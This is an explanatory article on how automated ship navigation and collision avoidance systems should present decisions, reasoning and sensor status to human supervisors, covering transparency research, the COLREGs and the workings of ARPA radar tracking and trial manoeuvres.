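# What an automated navigation system should show its human supervisor

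## The supervisor, the automated ship and the design question

An automated navigation system is software that steers a ship along its route. More capable versions include a collision avoidance system, which detects nearby vessels, works out which of them pose a risk, and then proposes a manoeuvre or carries one out. A person, the supervisor, usually stays responsible for the outcome. The supervisor watches the system from the bridge or a control room ashore and can overrule it.

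The supervisor depends on a display, and no display can show everything in the system. Suppose a ship in a busy strait has twenty other vessels in range. For each one, the software might hold a position, a course, a speed, a predicted passing distance, a time of passing, a vessel type, a list of the sensors that detected it and an estimate of how far to trust them. That makes 160 items, most of which change every few seconds. The system also holds the health of the equipment, the manoeuvres the software has computed and rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them. Nobody can read all that while also watching the sea, so a designer has to choose, long before the voyage, what the supervisor will see.

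### How a navigator avoids a collision

On an ordinary ship the officer on watch does the whole job, starting with looking out of the window. Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, requires a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions (*COLREG*, current edition, 2026).

On a modern bridge those means include radar, the automatic identification system (AIS) and the electronic chart. Radar sends out pulses and displays the echoes, so it works in the dark and in fog and needs no cooperation from the other vessel. AIS receives radio reports in which other ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. It supplies names and ship types, which radar cannot, but a vessel with no transmitter doesn't appear on it, and a vessel with a faulty one appears in the wrong place.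 The electronic chart shows depths, land and the planned route. Navigators call the vessel they are on "own ship" and any other vessel or object they follow a "target".

Two numbers describe the danger from a target. The CPA (closest point of approach) is the distance at which the target will pass if neither vessel changes course or speed, and the TCPA is the time until then. Radar computes both for every target it tracks. If the CPA is 0.2 nautical miles and the TCPA is 15 minutes, the ships are on course to pass about 370 metres apart in 15 minutes, which is uncomfortably close for large ships in open water. Both numbers go out of date as soon as either ship turns or changes speed.

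The navigator then has to determine which vessel must keep clear. When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires this give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action". Rule 17 requires the other, the stand-on vessel, to hold its course and speed so that its movements are predictable, but allows it to act once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to. (The quotation is from the US inland rules, in OpenJurist's *Conduct of vessels in sight of one another*; the international text is the same for a simple crossing.) Under other rules, an overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes, and two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard.

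Much of this is judgement, since the rules give no figure for "early" or "substantial". But a navigator who has watched a target for ten minutes, checked the radar against the view from the window and picked a turn does not need that turn explained, having learned the reasons for it while doing that work.

### From navigating to supervising

A collision avoidance system takes over most of that work. The software reads the sensors, computes the CPAs, classifies each encounter as crossing, head-on or overtaking, and selects a manoeuvre. The navigator's job becomes what human-factors researchers call supervisory control, in which a person monitors a machine performing the task and steps in when necessary.

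When a navigator becomes a supervisor, the question changes from "what should I do about that ship?" to "is what the machine is about to do all right?" Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the Norwegian ship classification society DNV, has done much of the work on what a supervisor needs to answer it. To try out their draft displays, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, had two licensed navigators think aloud over five traffic situations. They wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would solve each conflict, not how the navigators would have solved it themselves.

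That is hard to know, because the supervisor must understand the traffic well enough to tell a good manoeuvre from a bad one, and must now also understand the software. The supervisor also turns to the problem later, and with less sense of the situation, than someone who has been steering all along. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), starts from the concern that well-known difficulties of the supervisory role may weaken a person's ability to intervene. Moving the supervisor ashore adds to these difficulties, because the supervisor can no longer look out of a window or feel the deck heel when the ship turns.

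### Automated ships in service in 2026

A few such ships exist, though most of the larger ones still carry a crew. Japan has gone furthest with commercial vessels. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that a passenger ferry, two container ships and a roll-on, roll-off cargo ship passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026. They may navigate without human intervention in designated areas and under certain conditions. One of them, the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, works a 1,600-kilometre round trip through thick fog and crowds of fishing boats. Nippon.com's *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that two shore centres support the ships, and that a ship changes course under way when a centre transmits a new route. When the ferry entered service, however,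 its operator said that it would make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better, according to a December 2025 news item from JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

Norway is moving ship jobs ashore one at a time. In February 2026 the operating company Massterly began a trial in which one person in a shore centre oversees three cargo ships, the *Yara Birkeland*, the *Marit* and the *Therese*, while bridge crews remain aboard, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) describes three ships that already sail without a chief engineer because one engineer ashore looks after all of them. The navigator is meant to move ashore next, followed by the captain.

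Vessels with nobody aboard are mostly small. The 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* inspects gas infrastructure between Norway and Britain under a Norwegian certificate that the British authorities accept, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, says the present market is for craft of this kind, which survey seabeds and inspect pipelines, and regards the crewless ocean freighter as a longer-term prospect. On big ships, most recent projects offer "assisted navigation", which supports the officers on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (2026). The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships took effect only on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*.

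The typical supervisor in 2026, then, is an officer on a bridge with a new screen. The industry is building towards shore operators who each supervise several ships. Designing for them is harder, because they have less time per ship and only the screen to rely on.

### Situation awareness and transparency

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what a person in charge needs to have in mind. Mica Endsley's standard definition gives it three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a navigator perceives an echo on the starboard bow, understands that it is a crossing vessel to which own ship must give way, and foresees that the two will pass far too close in fifteen minutes unless own ship turns.

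A supervisor needs all three levels for both the traffic and the navigation software. Someone can understand the traffic perfectly and still not know whether the software has detected the crossing vessel, or whether their own ship is starting to turn because of that vessel or another one.

A display is transparent if it gives the supervisor the second kind of awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues, following Endsley, define transparency as letting the supervisor see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In one of their sample displays, own ship is meeting another vessel head-on. The screen shows that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and that it intends to give way. This covers the "what" and the "next", which is enough for the supervisor to check that the turn goes the right way. To check whether the software has taken account of a third vessel, the supervisor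 also needs some of the "why".

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) illustrates the problem of unexplained decisions with a highly automated car that suddenly instructs its driver to move into the opposite lane. The driver can't see why, and most people would refuse. They might be right to, or the car's sensors might have detected an obstacle in the road that the driver hasn't seen. Without the reason, the driver can only obey or refuse blindly. A supervisor at sea who sees an unexplained turn is in much the same position.

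### Facts about the world and facts about the system

Two kinds of information must share the limited space on the screen. One kind describes the ship's surroundings, such as where a target is, how it is moving and how deep the water is. The other describes the system, such as which sensor supplied a given course, how likely the figure is to be right, how the software interprets it and what the software will do. The two kinds come in pairs, as these invented examples show.

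| Fact about the world | Fact about the system that goes with it |
|---|---|
| The target's course is 210 degrees | The course comes from AIS alone; radar has no echo there |
| The target is a fishing vessel | A camera classified it, with low confidence |
| The target will pass at 0.4 nautical miles | The software treats anything under 0.5 as a collision risk |
| There is shallow water to starboard | The software has ruled out a starboard turn |

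The boundary is not exact. A CPA, for example, is a prediction that software computes from measurements, so it can contain their errors even though it looks like a fact about the world. The distinction is still useful, because a display limited to the left-hand column gives the supervisor no way to tell good data from bad. It can show the same course in the same typeface for two targets, even if radar and AIS have agreed on one for ten minutes and the other rests on a single doubtful report.

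An officer who sees a small boat from the window also wants to know whether the system has detected it. The officer can tell only if the display marks what the system has detected, so that a missing mark means the boat has not been detected. An operator ashore has no window view to compare with the display, and so depends even more on the right-hand column.

Not every fact about the system belongs on the screen, though. Van de Merwe (2023), in the talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, distinguishes understanding a system in general from understanding it in its present context. The general understanding, which psychologists call a mental model, covers the system's logic, components, reliability, capabilities and limits. A person can acquire it beforehand, through training or from a manual. Understanding of the present context has to come from the display while the system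 is running, and the purpose of transparency is to provide it.

A rough test of whether a fact belongs in training or on the screen is whether it can change during a watch. Supervisors can learn ashore that the cameras see poorly in fog, but the screen has to show that the forward camera stopped working four minutes ago, since no manual could contain that. Supervisors need both the training and the display. A label reading "AIS only" doesn't help someone who never learned how AIS can mislead, and even a supervisor with excellent training can't guess which sensor has just failed.

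### Too little and too much

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two opposite design mistakes. If the display shows only isolated items, the supervisor may not get the full picture of the system's reasoning, and so cannot judge whether to step in. If it shows everything at once, it probably overloads the supervisor, who then misses the item that matters. They list this second danger among the limits of transparency, as information that gets "lost in the noise". They also list a limit that display designers could easily miss, which is that transparency achieves little if the supervisor has no means of control, such as a way to stop the ship from turning the wrong way.

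In 2023 these were reasoned expectations, and the experiments to test them came later. They are still plausible, and the second error is probably more tempting, because a fact missing from the screen is easy to point to after an accident, while one that was displayed but overlooked looks like the supervisor's fault.

No fixed amount of information avoids both errors, because the supervisor's needs change from moment to moment. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect these needs to depend on the type of encounter, its complexity, the degree of human oversight and the time left to intervene. A supervisor with one ship and twenty minutes can study the reasons for a manoeuvre, but the same person with three ships and two minutes needs the decision and perhaps one reason for it.

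The Norwegian shore centres address this by normally showing the crew only the most critical information for each ship, according to SINTEF. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that vessel. This is sensible, but two hard problems remain. Somebody has to decide which information is most critical, and the alert works only if the system can detect that it is in difficulty.

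Designers therefore have to consider each fact the system holds separately. Would it help the supervisor decide whether to intervene? If so, should it appear on the screen all the time, only when the supervisor asks for it, or only when something has gone wrong?

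## How to work out what a supervisor needs to know

Before deciding where each fact belongs, a designer needs a list of the facts. Human-factors researchers build one by asking about decisions. Asking navigators what they would like on the screen is quicker, but they are likely to describe the equipment they already use. Endsley, in *Determining SA requirements* (SA is situation awareness), calls the researchers' method goal-directed task analysis. The analyst finds out which goals a person must reach to do the job, which decisions those goals involve, and what information each decision requires.

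Van de Merwe and colleagues used this kind of task analysis to find the facts that matter in collision avoidance. They then sorted the facts by the stage of the software's work each belongs to, and built their displays from the sorted list.

### From goals to a list of facts

According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers watched navigators at work on the bridge, interviewed 11 of them and studied the COLREGs. Slides by van de Merwe also list written procedures, traffic situations and case studies as sources. The researchers used this material to identify the goals, decisions, tasks and information requirements of collision avoidance, both as navigators do it now and when they supervise a machine that does it. They checked the results in workshops with experts.

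*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) is a fully published example of what such an analysis produces. It covers how pilots bring a ship into one difficult berth at Trois-Rivières on the St Lawrence. An expert with more than 20 years' experience helped the researchers draft a breakdown of the manoeuvre. Eight pilots then watched a video of a docking and talked through it in interviews of one to two hours. The researchers sorted the transcripts into goals, decisions and information, and had the pilots correct interim versions.

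They identified 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 pieces of information. Of these pieces of information, 80 were things to perceive, 26 were things to understand and 10 were things to foresee. For the turn into the basin, the pilot has to perceive the current, the wind, the ship's position and its speed over the ground, among other things. The pilot uses these to work out how far the ship will drift and whether it is going too fast, then uses all of this to predict a few things, such as where the ship will be during the turn and at what speed. If the bridge instruments show only the 80 things to perceive, the pilot has to work out the other 36.

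Samples as small as 8 or 11 are normal for this work. Sharma, Nazir and Ernstsen (2019) interviewed seven experienced navigators for *Situation awareness information requirements for maritime navigation*. The aim is to find every decision in the job, not to estimate how many navigators hold an opinion, and people in the same trade make much the same decisions. Haffaci and colleagues found that the main goals and information requirements were similar for all eight pilots, even though pilots use two different strategies for that berth.

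The knowledge participants leave out is a bigger worry than the number of participants. The pilots worked from memory, and Haffaci and colleagues warn that the list may omit knowledge the pilots use without thinking. Pandemic restrictions kept the researchers off the ships. The bridge observations in van de Merwe's project should have caught some of what interviews miss.

The supervisor's part of the list has to come from reasoning rather than observation, because there were hardly any supervisors of collision avoidance systems to observe. If the software now makes a decision that the navigator used to make, the supervisor needs enough information to check that decision. This simplified table illustrates the reasoning and is not the project's own list.

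| Decision | What a navigator needs | What a supervisor needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vessel out there? | Radar echo, AIS report, view from the window | Whether the system has detected it, and with which sensors |
| Is there a risk of collision? | CPA and TCPA | Which targets the software counts as a risk |
| Who must give way? | Type of encounter, type of vessel | How the software has classified both |
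| What should own ship do? | Room to turn, depth, other traffic | The course and speed the software has chosen |
| Is it working? | Whether the CPA is growing | Whether the ship is carrying out the plan |

Everything in the right-hand column is a fact about the system, not about the ship's surroundings.

### Sorting the list by the software's four steps

To put the list in order, the researchers borrowed a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It divides any task of this kind into four steps:

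1. Information acquisition: the sensors pick up a vessel.
2. Information analysis: the software computes that the vessel will pass too close and classifies the encounter as a crossing.
3. Decision selection: the software chooses a turn to starboard.
4. Action implementation: the autopilot turns the ship.

Designers had used the model to decide which steps to automate. An ordinary ship's bridge already automates some of them. Procee, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation*, point out that ARPA, the radar function that tracks targets and computes their CPAs, automates acquisition and analysis. The officer still chooses the manoeuvre.

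Van de Merwe also used the model to decide what the machine should disclose to the person watching it. For ships, the slides rename the steps as condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control. A display can show the set of objects produced by detection, the picture of the risks produced by analysis, and the set of intended actions produced by planning.

Sorting the 116 facts this way gives each one a single place. It also groups them into transparency layers. Each layer holds the facts that belong to one step, so a designer can add or remove them together. An experimenter can then show one group of navigators the plan alone and another group the plan with the analysis, and compare how well they perform.

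But the four steps only give the order in which the software works. They don't determine which layer matters most to the supervisor.

### Starting from the decision

Van de Merwe and colleagues argue that a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then needs to "dig deeper" into its reasoning. They therefore put the decision first, reversing the more natural order, which would follow the software from sensor data to analysis to decision. A supervisor who wants to know how the software reached the decision can go back to the analysis, and then to the input data if they need the full picture. The action step has no separate layer, because by then the software has finished reasoning and is only executing the decision.

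*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), a paper from the same project, defines the minimum information as the system's decisions and planned action, with further layers to show its reasoning.

This order has advantages besides saving time. A supervisor trained as a navigator can judge the plan independently by comparing it with the traffic and the COLREGs. The plan also depends on every earlier step, so mistakes in those steps often show up in it. If the software mistakes a head-on encounter for one in which the other ship is overtaking and must keep clear, it will plan to hold its course, and the supervisor will see that no turn is planned. Checking the plan therefore tests all the earlier steps at once, although it doesn't show which one failed.

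### The head-on example, layer by layer

The group's head-on display, which shows a 12-degree turn to starboard, has three versions. Each is laid over a radar screen with own ship in the centre.

The sparsest version shows only the decision. A line marks the track that own ship will follow over the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" beside the ship mean that it intends to give way. A panel on the left lists the present and next actions, including the speed and the coming turn. Other vessels appear as ordinary radar targets. An experienced navigator will check the direction of the turn and judge whether a 12-degree turn is enough for the other ship to notice.

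The next version adds the software's analysis, showing which vessels it has taken into account. One target, on a collision course, turns red and is labelled "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. Another, which the software has classed as important during the manoeuvre, turns orange. An indicator around own ship marks where it has room to go in the next six minutes. Tables at the side give details of the targets and the factors used to choose a safe speed. The supervisor can now see that the software is turning to avoid the red ship and monitoring the orange one. If a third ship worries the supervisor but has no colour, that is a reason to look more closely.

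The fullest version also shows the system's inputs. It marks every detected target with a green circle and a provisional classification, and tables on the left show the state of the sensors. This is the only version in which a supervisor can tell a vessel that the software has detected and assessed as harmless from one it has not detected.

Each of the three versions shows more than the one before, and the last contains everything in the task analysis. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) later based a display on these layers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, adding short explanations of why the software preferred its manoeuvre to an alternative. They attached the explanations to the planning step because the software chooses between manoeuvres there.

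### Chen's model: plans, reasons and predictions

Van de Merwe's group based its layers on how the software works. The best-known alternative, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed in 2014 for soldiers working with robots, starts from the person's situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes its three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, how uncertain they are and how likely it is to succeed. These levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and foreseeing in situation awareness but, unlike those, are independent of one another, so a designer could show predictions without reasons.

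The paper gives an example of why the constraints matter. A machine shows that it based its plan on constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z no longer applies and tells the machine to ignore it. If the machine had shown only the plan, the operator might never have realised that a better one was available. Similarly, a supervisor at sea might hear by radio that a dredger has left the channel while the software is still planning around it.

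Much of the head-on display fits either model, but some facts fall at different levels in the two. Chen's model was not made for ships, so assigning facts to its levels here is a matter of interpretation.

| Fact in the head-on example | Step in van de Merwe's scheme | Level in Chen's model |
|---|---|---|
| A 12-degree turn to starboard is next | Decision | 1, plans |
| The red target is on a collision course | Analysis | 2, reasoning |
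| There is room to turn to starboard | Analysis | 2, constraints |
| How far off the red target will pass after the turn | No separate place | 3, predictions |
| State of the sensors | Acquisition, added last | 1, current state |

The four-step scheme omits the passing distance after the turn. The planned track shows where own ship is predicted to go, but the supervisor wants to know how the encounter will turn out, which also depends on the other ship. Some evidence suggests that people value such predictions. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad. When the display added predictions to the robot's plans and reasons, participants understood its reasoning better and foresaw its actions better, with no increase in workload. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. In the maritime study by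 Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, participants also preferred the layers that helped them look ahead.

In the robot experiment, even the sparsest display included what the robot perceived around it and how much of its resources remained. A designer who followed that pattern on a ship would show from the start that a camera had failed, whereas van de Merwe's order adds that information last.

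Even so, the four steps are probably better for drawing up the list. An engineer can go through the software and ask what each step produces, whereas "reasoning" in Chen's model could refer to almost anything the software does between reading the sensors and moving the rudder. Chen's model is more useful for checking a finished display, because it exposes missing predictions.

### Cognitive work analysis: what the situation allows

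Procee and colleagues use cognitive work analysis, which begins with what is physically and legally possible for a ship at sea, whoever is in charge. They argue that a list of goals and tasks can't be enough, because navigation is an open system in which weather, traffic and equipment combine in ways no designer can foresee. A display built around the expected decisions may lack the information needed for an unexpected one.

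Part of the analysis is a diagram called an abstraction hierarchy, which links purposes to the means of achieving them. The top level lists the purposes, which are making progress, keeping clear of ships and objects, and keeping clear of the seabed below and bridges above. Progress depends on direction and speed, which depend on the rate of turn and acceleration. Those depend on the forces from the rudder and the propeller. Reading down the diagram shows how each purpose is achieved, and reading up shows why each means is needed. A ship can keep clear of another only by changing direction or speed, so separation competes with progress.

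The result is a display of limits and possibilities. The authors imagined a headset that overlays the navigator's view of the sea. In their sketch, a red box marks a dangerous ship, a red fence marks the water to avoid, and green lights like those of a runway mark a suggested route. In the head-on case, the display would show the water that own ship must stay out of. The supervisor could check any plan against it, including one that nobody had anticipated. Later designs that map the safe courses and speeds build on the same idea.

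The method is weak for supervision because it was not meant for that purpose. Procee and colleagues wrote for a navigator who makes the decisions, and said that automated collision avoidance had not gained acceptance. A display of the situation's constraints doesn't show what the software has detected or why it chose one safe course over another. The supervisor may see that a turn is safe and still not know whether the software is responding to the right ship. Van de Merwe's displays combine elements of both approaches, since the indicator of room to manoeuvre shows a constraint of the situation as the software represents it.

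Software draws the red fence and the indicator from sensor data, so if the sensors miss a boat, both will show open water where the boat is.

### When the plan looks right and the data are wrong

Suppose the head-on encounter happens again, with a supervisor ashore. The ship uses a forward camera to find small boats that give a poor radar echo, but the camera stopped working ten minutes ago. A wooden fishing boat with no AIS transmitter lies off the starboard bow, and the software has not detected it.

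The plan is a 12-degree turn to starboard to give way, as the rules require. The analysis makes the plan look even better because it shows the oncoming ship in red, labels the encounter correctly, and indicates plenty of room to starboard. The radar shows nothing where the boat is. The only warning is a line in the sensor table, which is in the last layer.

The supervisor is supposed to investigate further when something about a decision needs explaining. Nothing about this decision does, so a supervisor who doesn't know about the camera has every reason to approve it. A supervisor who did know might still be unaware of the boat, but might slow the ship, ask someone aboard to look, or delay the turn.

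Some bad inputs are easier to notice. If the software classifies a false echo as a ship, it will probably make a turn for no visible reason, and an alert supervisor will question it. Starting from the decision works well for errors that lead to strange plans but badly when something is missing from the data, because a plan made without detecting a boat looks the same as a plan made when no boat is there.

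Seafarers recognise that faulty input can lead to wrong advice. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed mariners and nautical students pictures of a collision avoidance assistant at work and received 66 completed responses. None of the pictures contained a deliberate error, but participants raised faulty sensors, jamming and false GPS signals when asked about disadvantages. One wrote that "if sensors fail, or the input is faulty", the assistant's decisions can be wrong. The researchers also list the risk that wrong input may still produce advice that follows the rules, as in the case of the fishing boat.

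Research on these displays has mostly avoided faulty inputs. Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations that varied the type of encounter, the density of traffic and the room to manoeuvre, but they left out weather and technical failures. The sensor tables in their fullest display therefore never showed a failure. Jose and colleagues assumed that the software had perfect position data for all targets. So the preference for starting from the decision is based on situations in which the inputs were sound.

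In the traditional decision process that Procee and colleagues describe, the officer first compares independent sensors to confirm that a detected object exists and is where it appears to be, and only then considers what it means. Experienced officers skip steps when they recognise a situation, and Procee and colleagues want a new display to help them notice when they have skipped too far. Showing a plan on its own encourages the same kind of shortcut. According to the paper, officers on today's bridges already seldom check ARPA's plotting, and misplaced trust in it has on a few occasions led to accidents.

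The decision-first order ranks facts by how soon a supervisor normally needs them. It doesn't force designers to hide sensor status behind a menu, and the fullest display shows the sensor tables the whole time. But a supervisor can easily miss a line in a table when everything else looks right, and a display that shows only the recommended minimum leaves the tables out.

It is better to let a fact move between layers. While all the sensors work, their status can stay in the background. Once one has failed in a way that could affect the manoeuvre, the display should show the failure beside the plan, for example as "12 degrees to starboard, forward camera out". Knowing about the failure would change how a supervisor judges the plan, and that is a better test of a fact's importance than the step at which it arose. This approach works only for failures that the system can detect. Van de Merwe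 leaves open whether the supervisor should have to notice that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should report it.

### What the list leaves open

A task analysis identifies the facts that might matter, but van de Merwe and colleagues are clear that it doesn't determine how many of them to show, or when. The docking study identified 116 pieces of information for one manoeuvre at one berth, but a designer with room for only 20 couldn't tell from the analysis which to keep. Counting how many decisions use each fact would give a rough but poor ranking, because a fact such as the state of the forward camera may affect no decisions for months and then affect the most important one.

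A designer also can't work out from theory how much information to show. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies of people working with automated systems. Showing the machine's reasoning generally improved their performance, but in some of the studies adding more information made it worse. None of those systems was a ship, and the people using them had different tasks and different amounts of time. The only way to find out how much information a supervisor can use is to test the display with supervisors, so Van de Merwe's group went on to test its own layers on 34 navigators.

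## What radar and ARPA show about other vessels

The automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) is a computer that tracks other vessels. Long before autonomous ships existed, regulators had to decide how much of its work an officer should see. IMO adopted its first *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* in 1979 and a revision with the same title, resolution A.823(19), in 1995. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (resolution MSC.192(79), 2004) covers radars installed since July 2008 and calls the function "target tracking".

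ARPA replaced plotting by hand, in which officers marked an echo's position every few minutes, drew a line through the marks and measured how close the line ran to their own ship. The 1995 standard is meant to ensure that an officer with ARPA can handle several targets as effectively as one target plotted by hand.

### How an echo becomes a track

A single encounter illustrates the whole process. Own ship is steering due north (course 000) at 12 knots. Another vessel is 8 nautical miles away to the north-east, on bearing 045, and is steering due west (course 270), also at 12 knots.

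Tracking starts with acquisition, which means choosing an echo to follow. The officer can pick one on the screen. On ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more, the radar must also be able to acquire targets automatically inside an area the officer defines. *ARP Operation*, part of a Furuno radar manual, describes one such system. The software traces the nearest coastline and ignores echoes behind it. It treats every smaller echo as a possible ship and measures its range and bearing on each turn of the antenna. It starts a track once the measurements are as consistent as a real target's would be.

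The software has to find the same target again on every later scan. It typically predicts where the target should be and looks for an echo near that point. This is easy with one ship in open water and harder when two ships pass close together.

The track also needs smoothing. An antenna that turns 20 times a minute produces a new echo every three seconds, during which the target in the example gets 26 metres closer. The radar can't measure the target's position that finely. The accuracy figures in the 1995 IMO standard assume that the reflecting point moves along a 200-metre ship with a standard deviation of 30 metres. A course calculated from two successive echoes would therefore vary widely. The target closes by more than 500 metres in one minute and nearly 1,600 in three, so the same error affects a course calculated over those periods far less.

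Tracking software commonly compares each new echo with the predicted position and moves the track only part of the way towards the echo. If the software expects a range of 7.95 miles, measures 7.97 and corrects by a quarter of the difference, it records 7.955. Small corrections keep the displayed course steady, but they make the tracker slow to respond to a real turn, because the first echoes after a turn begins look like measurement error. IMO asks for both effective smoothing and the earliest possible detection of manoeuvres, so manufacturers have to compromise between the two. In Furuno's system, the displayed course of a turning target lags by 15 to 30 seconds when the relative speed is high.

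This is why the 2004 standard requires the radar to show the trend of a target's motion within one minute of acquisition and its predicted motion within three minutes. The 1995 standard restarts both periods whenever the target or own ship completes a manoeuvre. The Furuno display shows the officer which stage a track has reached. The symbol has a broken outline at first, a vector appears within 20 scans, and the symbol becomes a small circle within 60 scans to show that tracking is steady. At 20 scans a minute, these limits match IMO's deadlines of one and three minutes.

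Echoes also appear intermittently, especially in rough seas. The radar must keep following a target that is clearly distinguishable in only five of ten successive scans.

### Calculating the CPA and TCPA

ARPA extends the present motion of both ships in a straight line and finds the moment when they are closest.

Let x and y be the target's distance east and north of own ship, in nautical miles. Let u and v be its speed east and north relative to own ship, in knots. After t hours the target will be at x + ut east and y + vt north, so the square of its distance is (x + ut)² + (y + vt)². This is smallest when its rate of change is zero, which gives:

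TCPA = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

CPA = |xv − yu| / √(u² + v²)

In the example, the target is 5.66 miles east and 5.66 miles north. It moves west at 12 knots, so u is −12. Own ship moves north at 12 knots, which makes the target appear to move south at the same speed, so v is also −12. The TCPA is 135.8 / 288 = 0.47 hours, or about 28 minutes. The two terms in the CPA formula cancel, so the CPA is 0 and the ships will collide if neither changes course or speed.

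A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If the two ships have the same course and speed, the distance between them never changes, so the formulas divide by zero.

An officer at the window could reach the same conclusion from the bearing. After ten minutes the target is 5.2 miles away and still on bearing 045. Seafarers traditionally treat a steady bearing and a shrinking range as a sign of a collision course. The formulas also give the time left and, when the CPA isn't zero, how far apart the vessels will pass.

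### True and relative vectors

Numbers describe one target at a time. To show all the targets at once, ARPA draws a line, called a vector, from each target to where it will be after a period the officer chooses. A true vector shows the target's own course and speed. A relative vector shows its movement as seen from own ship, which u and v describe.

With a six-minute setting, the target in the example has a true vector 1.2 miles long that points west. Its relative vector is 1.7 miles long and points south-west, straight at own ship. The maker's manual page *Relative Vector and True Vector* recommends relative vectors for predicting collisions, because the officer can quickly see which ones point towards own ship. It recommends true vectors for avoiding collisions, because they show which way each ship is heading, which the officer needs to know to apply the COLREGs.

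True and relative vectors can look the same on the screen, and in this encounter mistaking either for the other makes a collision course look safe. An officer who takes the true vector for a relative one sees a line running west, well to the north, and concludes that the target will pass 5.7 miles ahead. An officer who takes the relative vector for a true one sees a ship steering south-west at 17 knots, which would cross astern and come no closer than about 2.5 miles.

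An alert officer can find clues to the vector mode on the display. In relative mode, for example, an anchored buoy has a vector because own ship's movement makes it seem to move. IMO's 2004 standard still requires a permanent indication of the vector mode, the vector time and the stabilization, which is whether the display measures movement against the water or the seabed. IMO's *Training in the Use of Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPA)* (1981) adds that officers must learn when to use each kind of vector and what they gain by switching between them.

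### Trying a turn before making it

Own ship has the target on its starboard side and must give way. ARPA's trial manoeuvre lets the officer enter a new course or speed and see how every tracked target would then pass. It repeats the same calculation with own ship's new velocity. On course 030, own ship would move 6 knots east and 10.4 knots north, so u becomes −18 and v becomes −10.4. The CPA rises to about 2.1 miles and the TCPA falls to about 22 minutes.

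This table gives the results of several trials at 12 knots. It treats each turn as instantaneous.

| Trial course | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes from now) | How own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, no change | 0 | 28 | Collision |
| 015 | 1.0 | 25 | Astern of the target |
| 030 | 2.1 | 22 | Astern of the target |
| 030, after waiting 10 minutes | 1.3 | 24 | Astern of the target |
| 330 | 2.1 | 39 | Ahead of the target |

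Waiting ten minutes reduces the passing distance by more than a third. IMO requires the simulation to include a time to the manoeuvre, with a countdown, so an officer can see this reduction before deciding to wait.

In the last row, a 30-degree turn to port gives the same 2.1-mile CPA as a 30-degree turn to starboard, but it takes own ship across the other vessel's bow, which Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid if it can. A display that ranked manoeuvres by CPA alone would rank the two turns equally.

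A simulated trial maneuver is dangerous if somebody mistakes it for the real picture. The standard therefore requires a clear label on the trial, and the radar must keep tracking and showing actual target data while the trial runs. The simulation must also account for how own ship turns and changes speed, since a loaded tanker takes far longer to reach its new course than the table assumes. According to the manual page *Trial Maneuver*, the result depends on the ship's turning and acceleration figures having been entered correctly at installation. An officer on watch would struggle to tell from the screen if those figures were wrong.

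The trial manoeuvre function can badly mislead people who are unfamiliar with it. *Close-quarters situation between passenger cruise ship Costa Atlantica and car carrier Grand Neptune* (2008), a report by Britain's marine accident investigators, MAIB, describes a case in the Dover Strait. In the early hours of 15 May 2008, the *Costa Atlantica*, with 1,697 passengers aboard, had to cross a lane of south-west bound traffic. It went between two ships that were less than 3 miles apart, according to MAIB, and doing 17 and 18 knots. The master based this decision on a trial manoeuvre, but neither the master nor the officer of the watch was familiar with the function, and its result was inaccurate. The *Grand Neptune* had to turn hard to starboard and make a full circle to keep clear. The bridge team also did not realise that ARPA data may be inaccurate while their own ship is manoeuvring.

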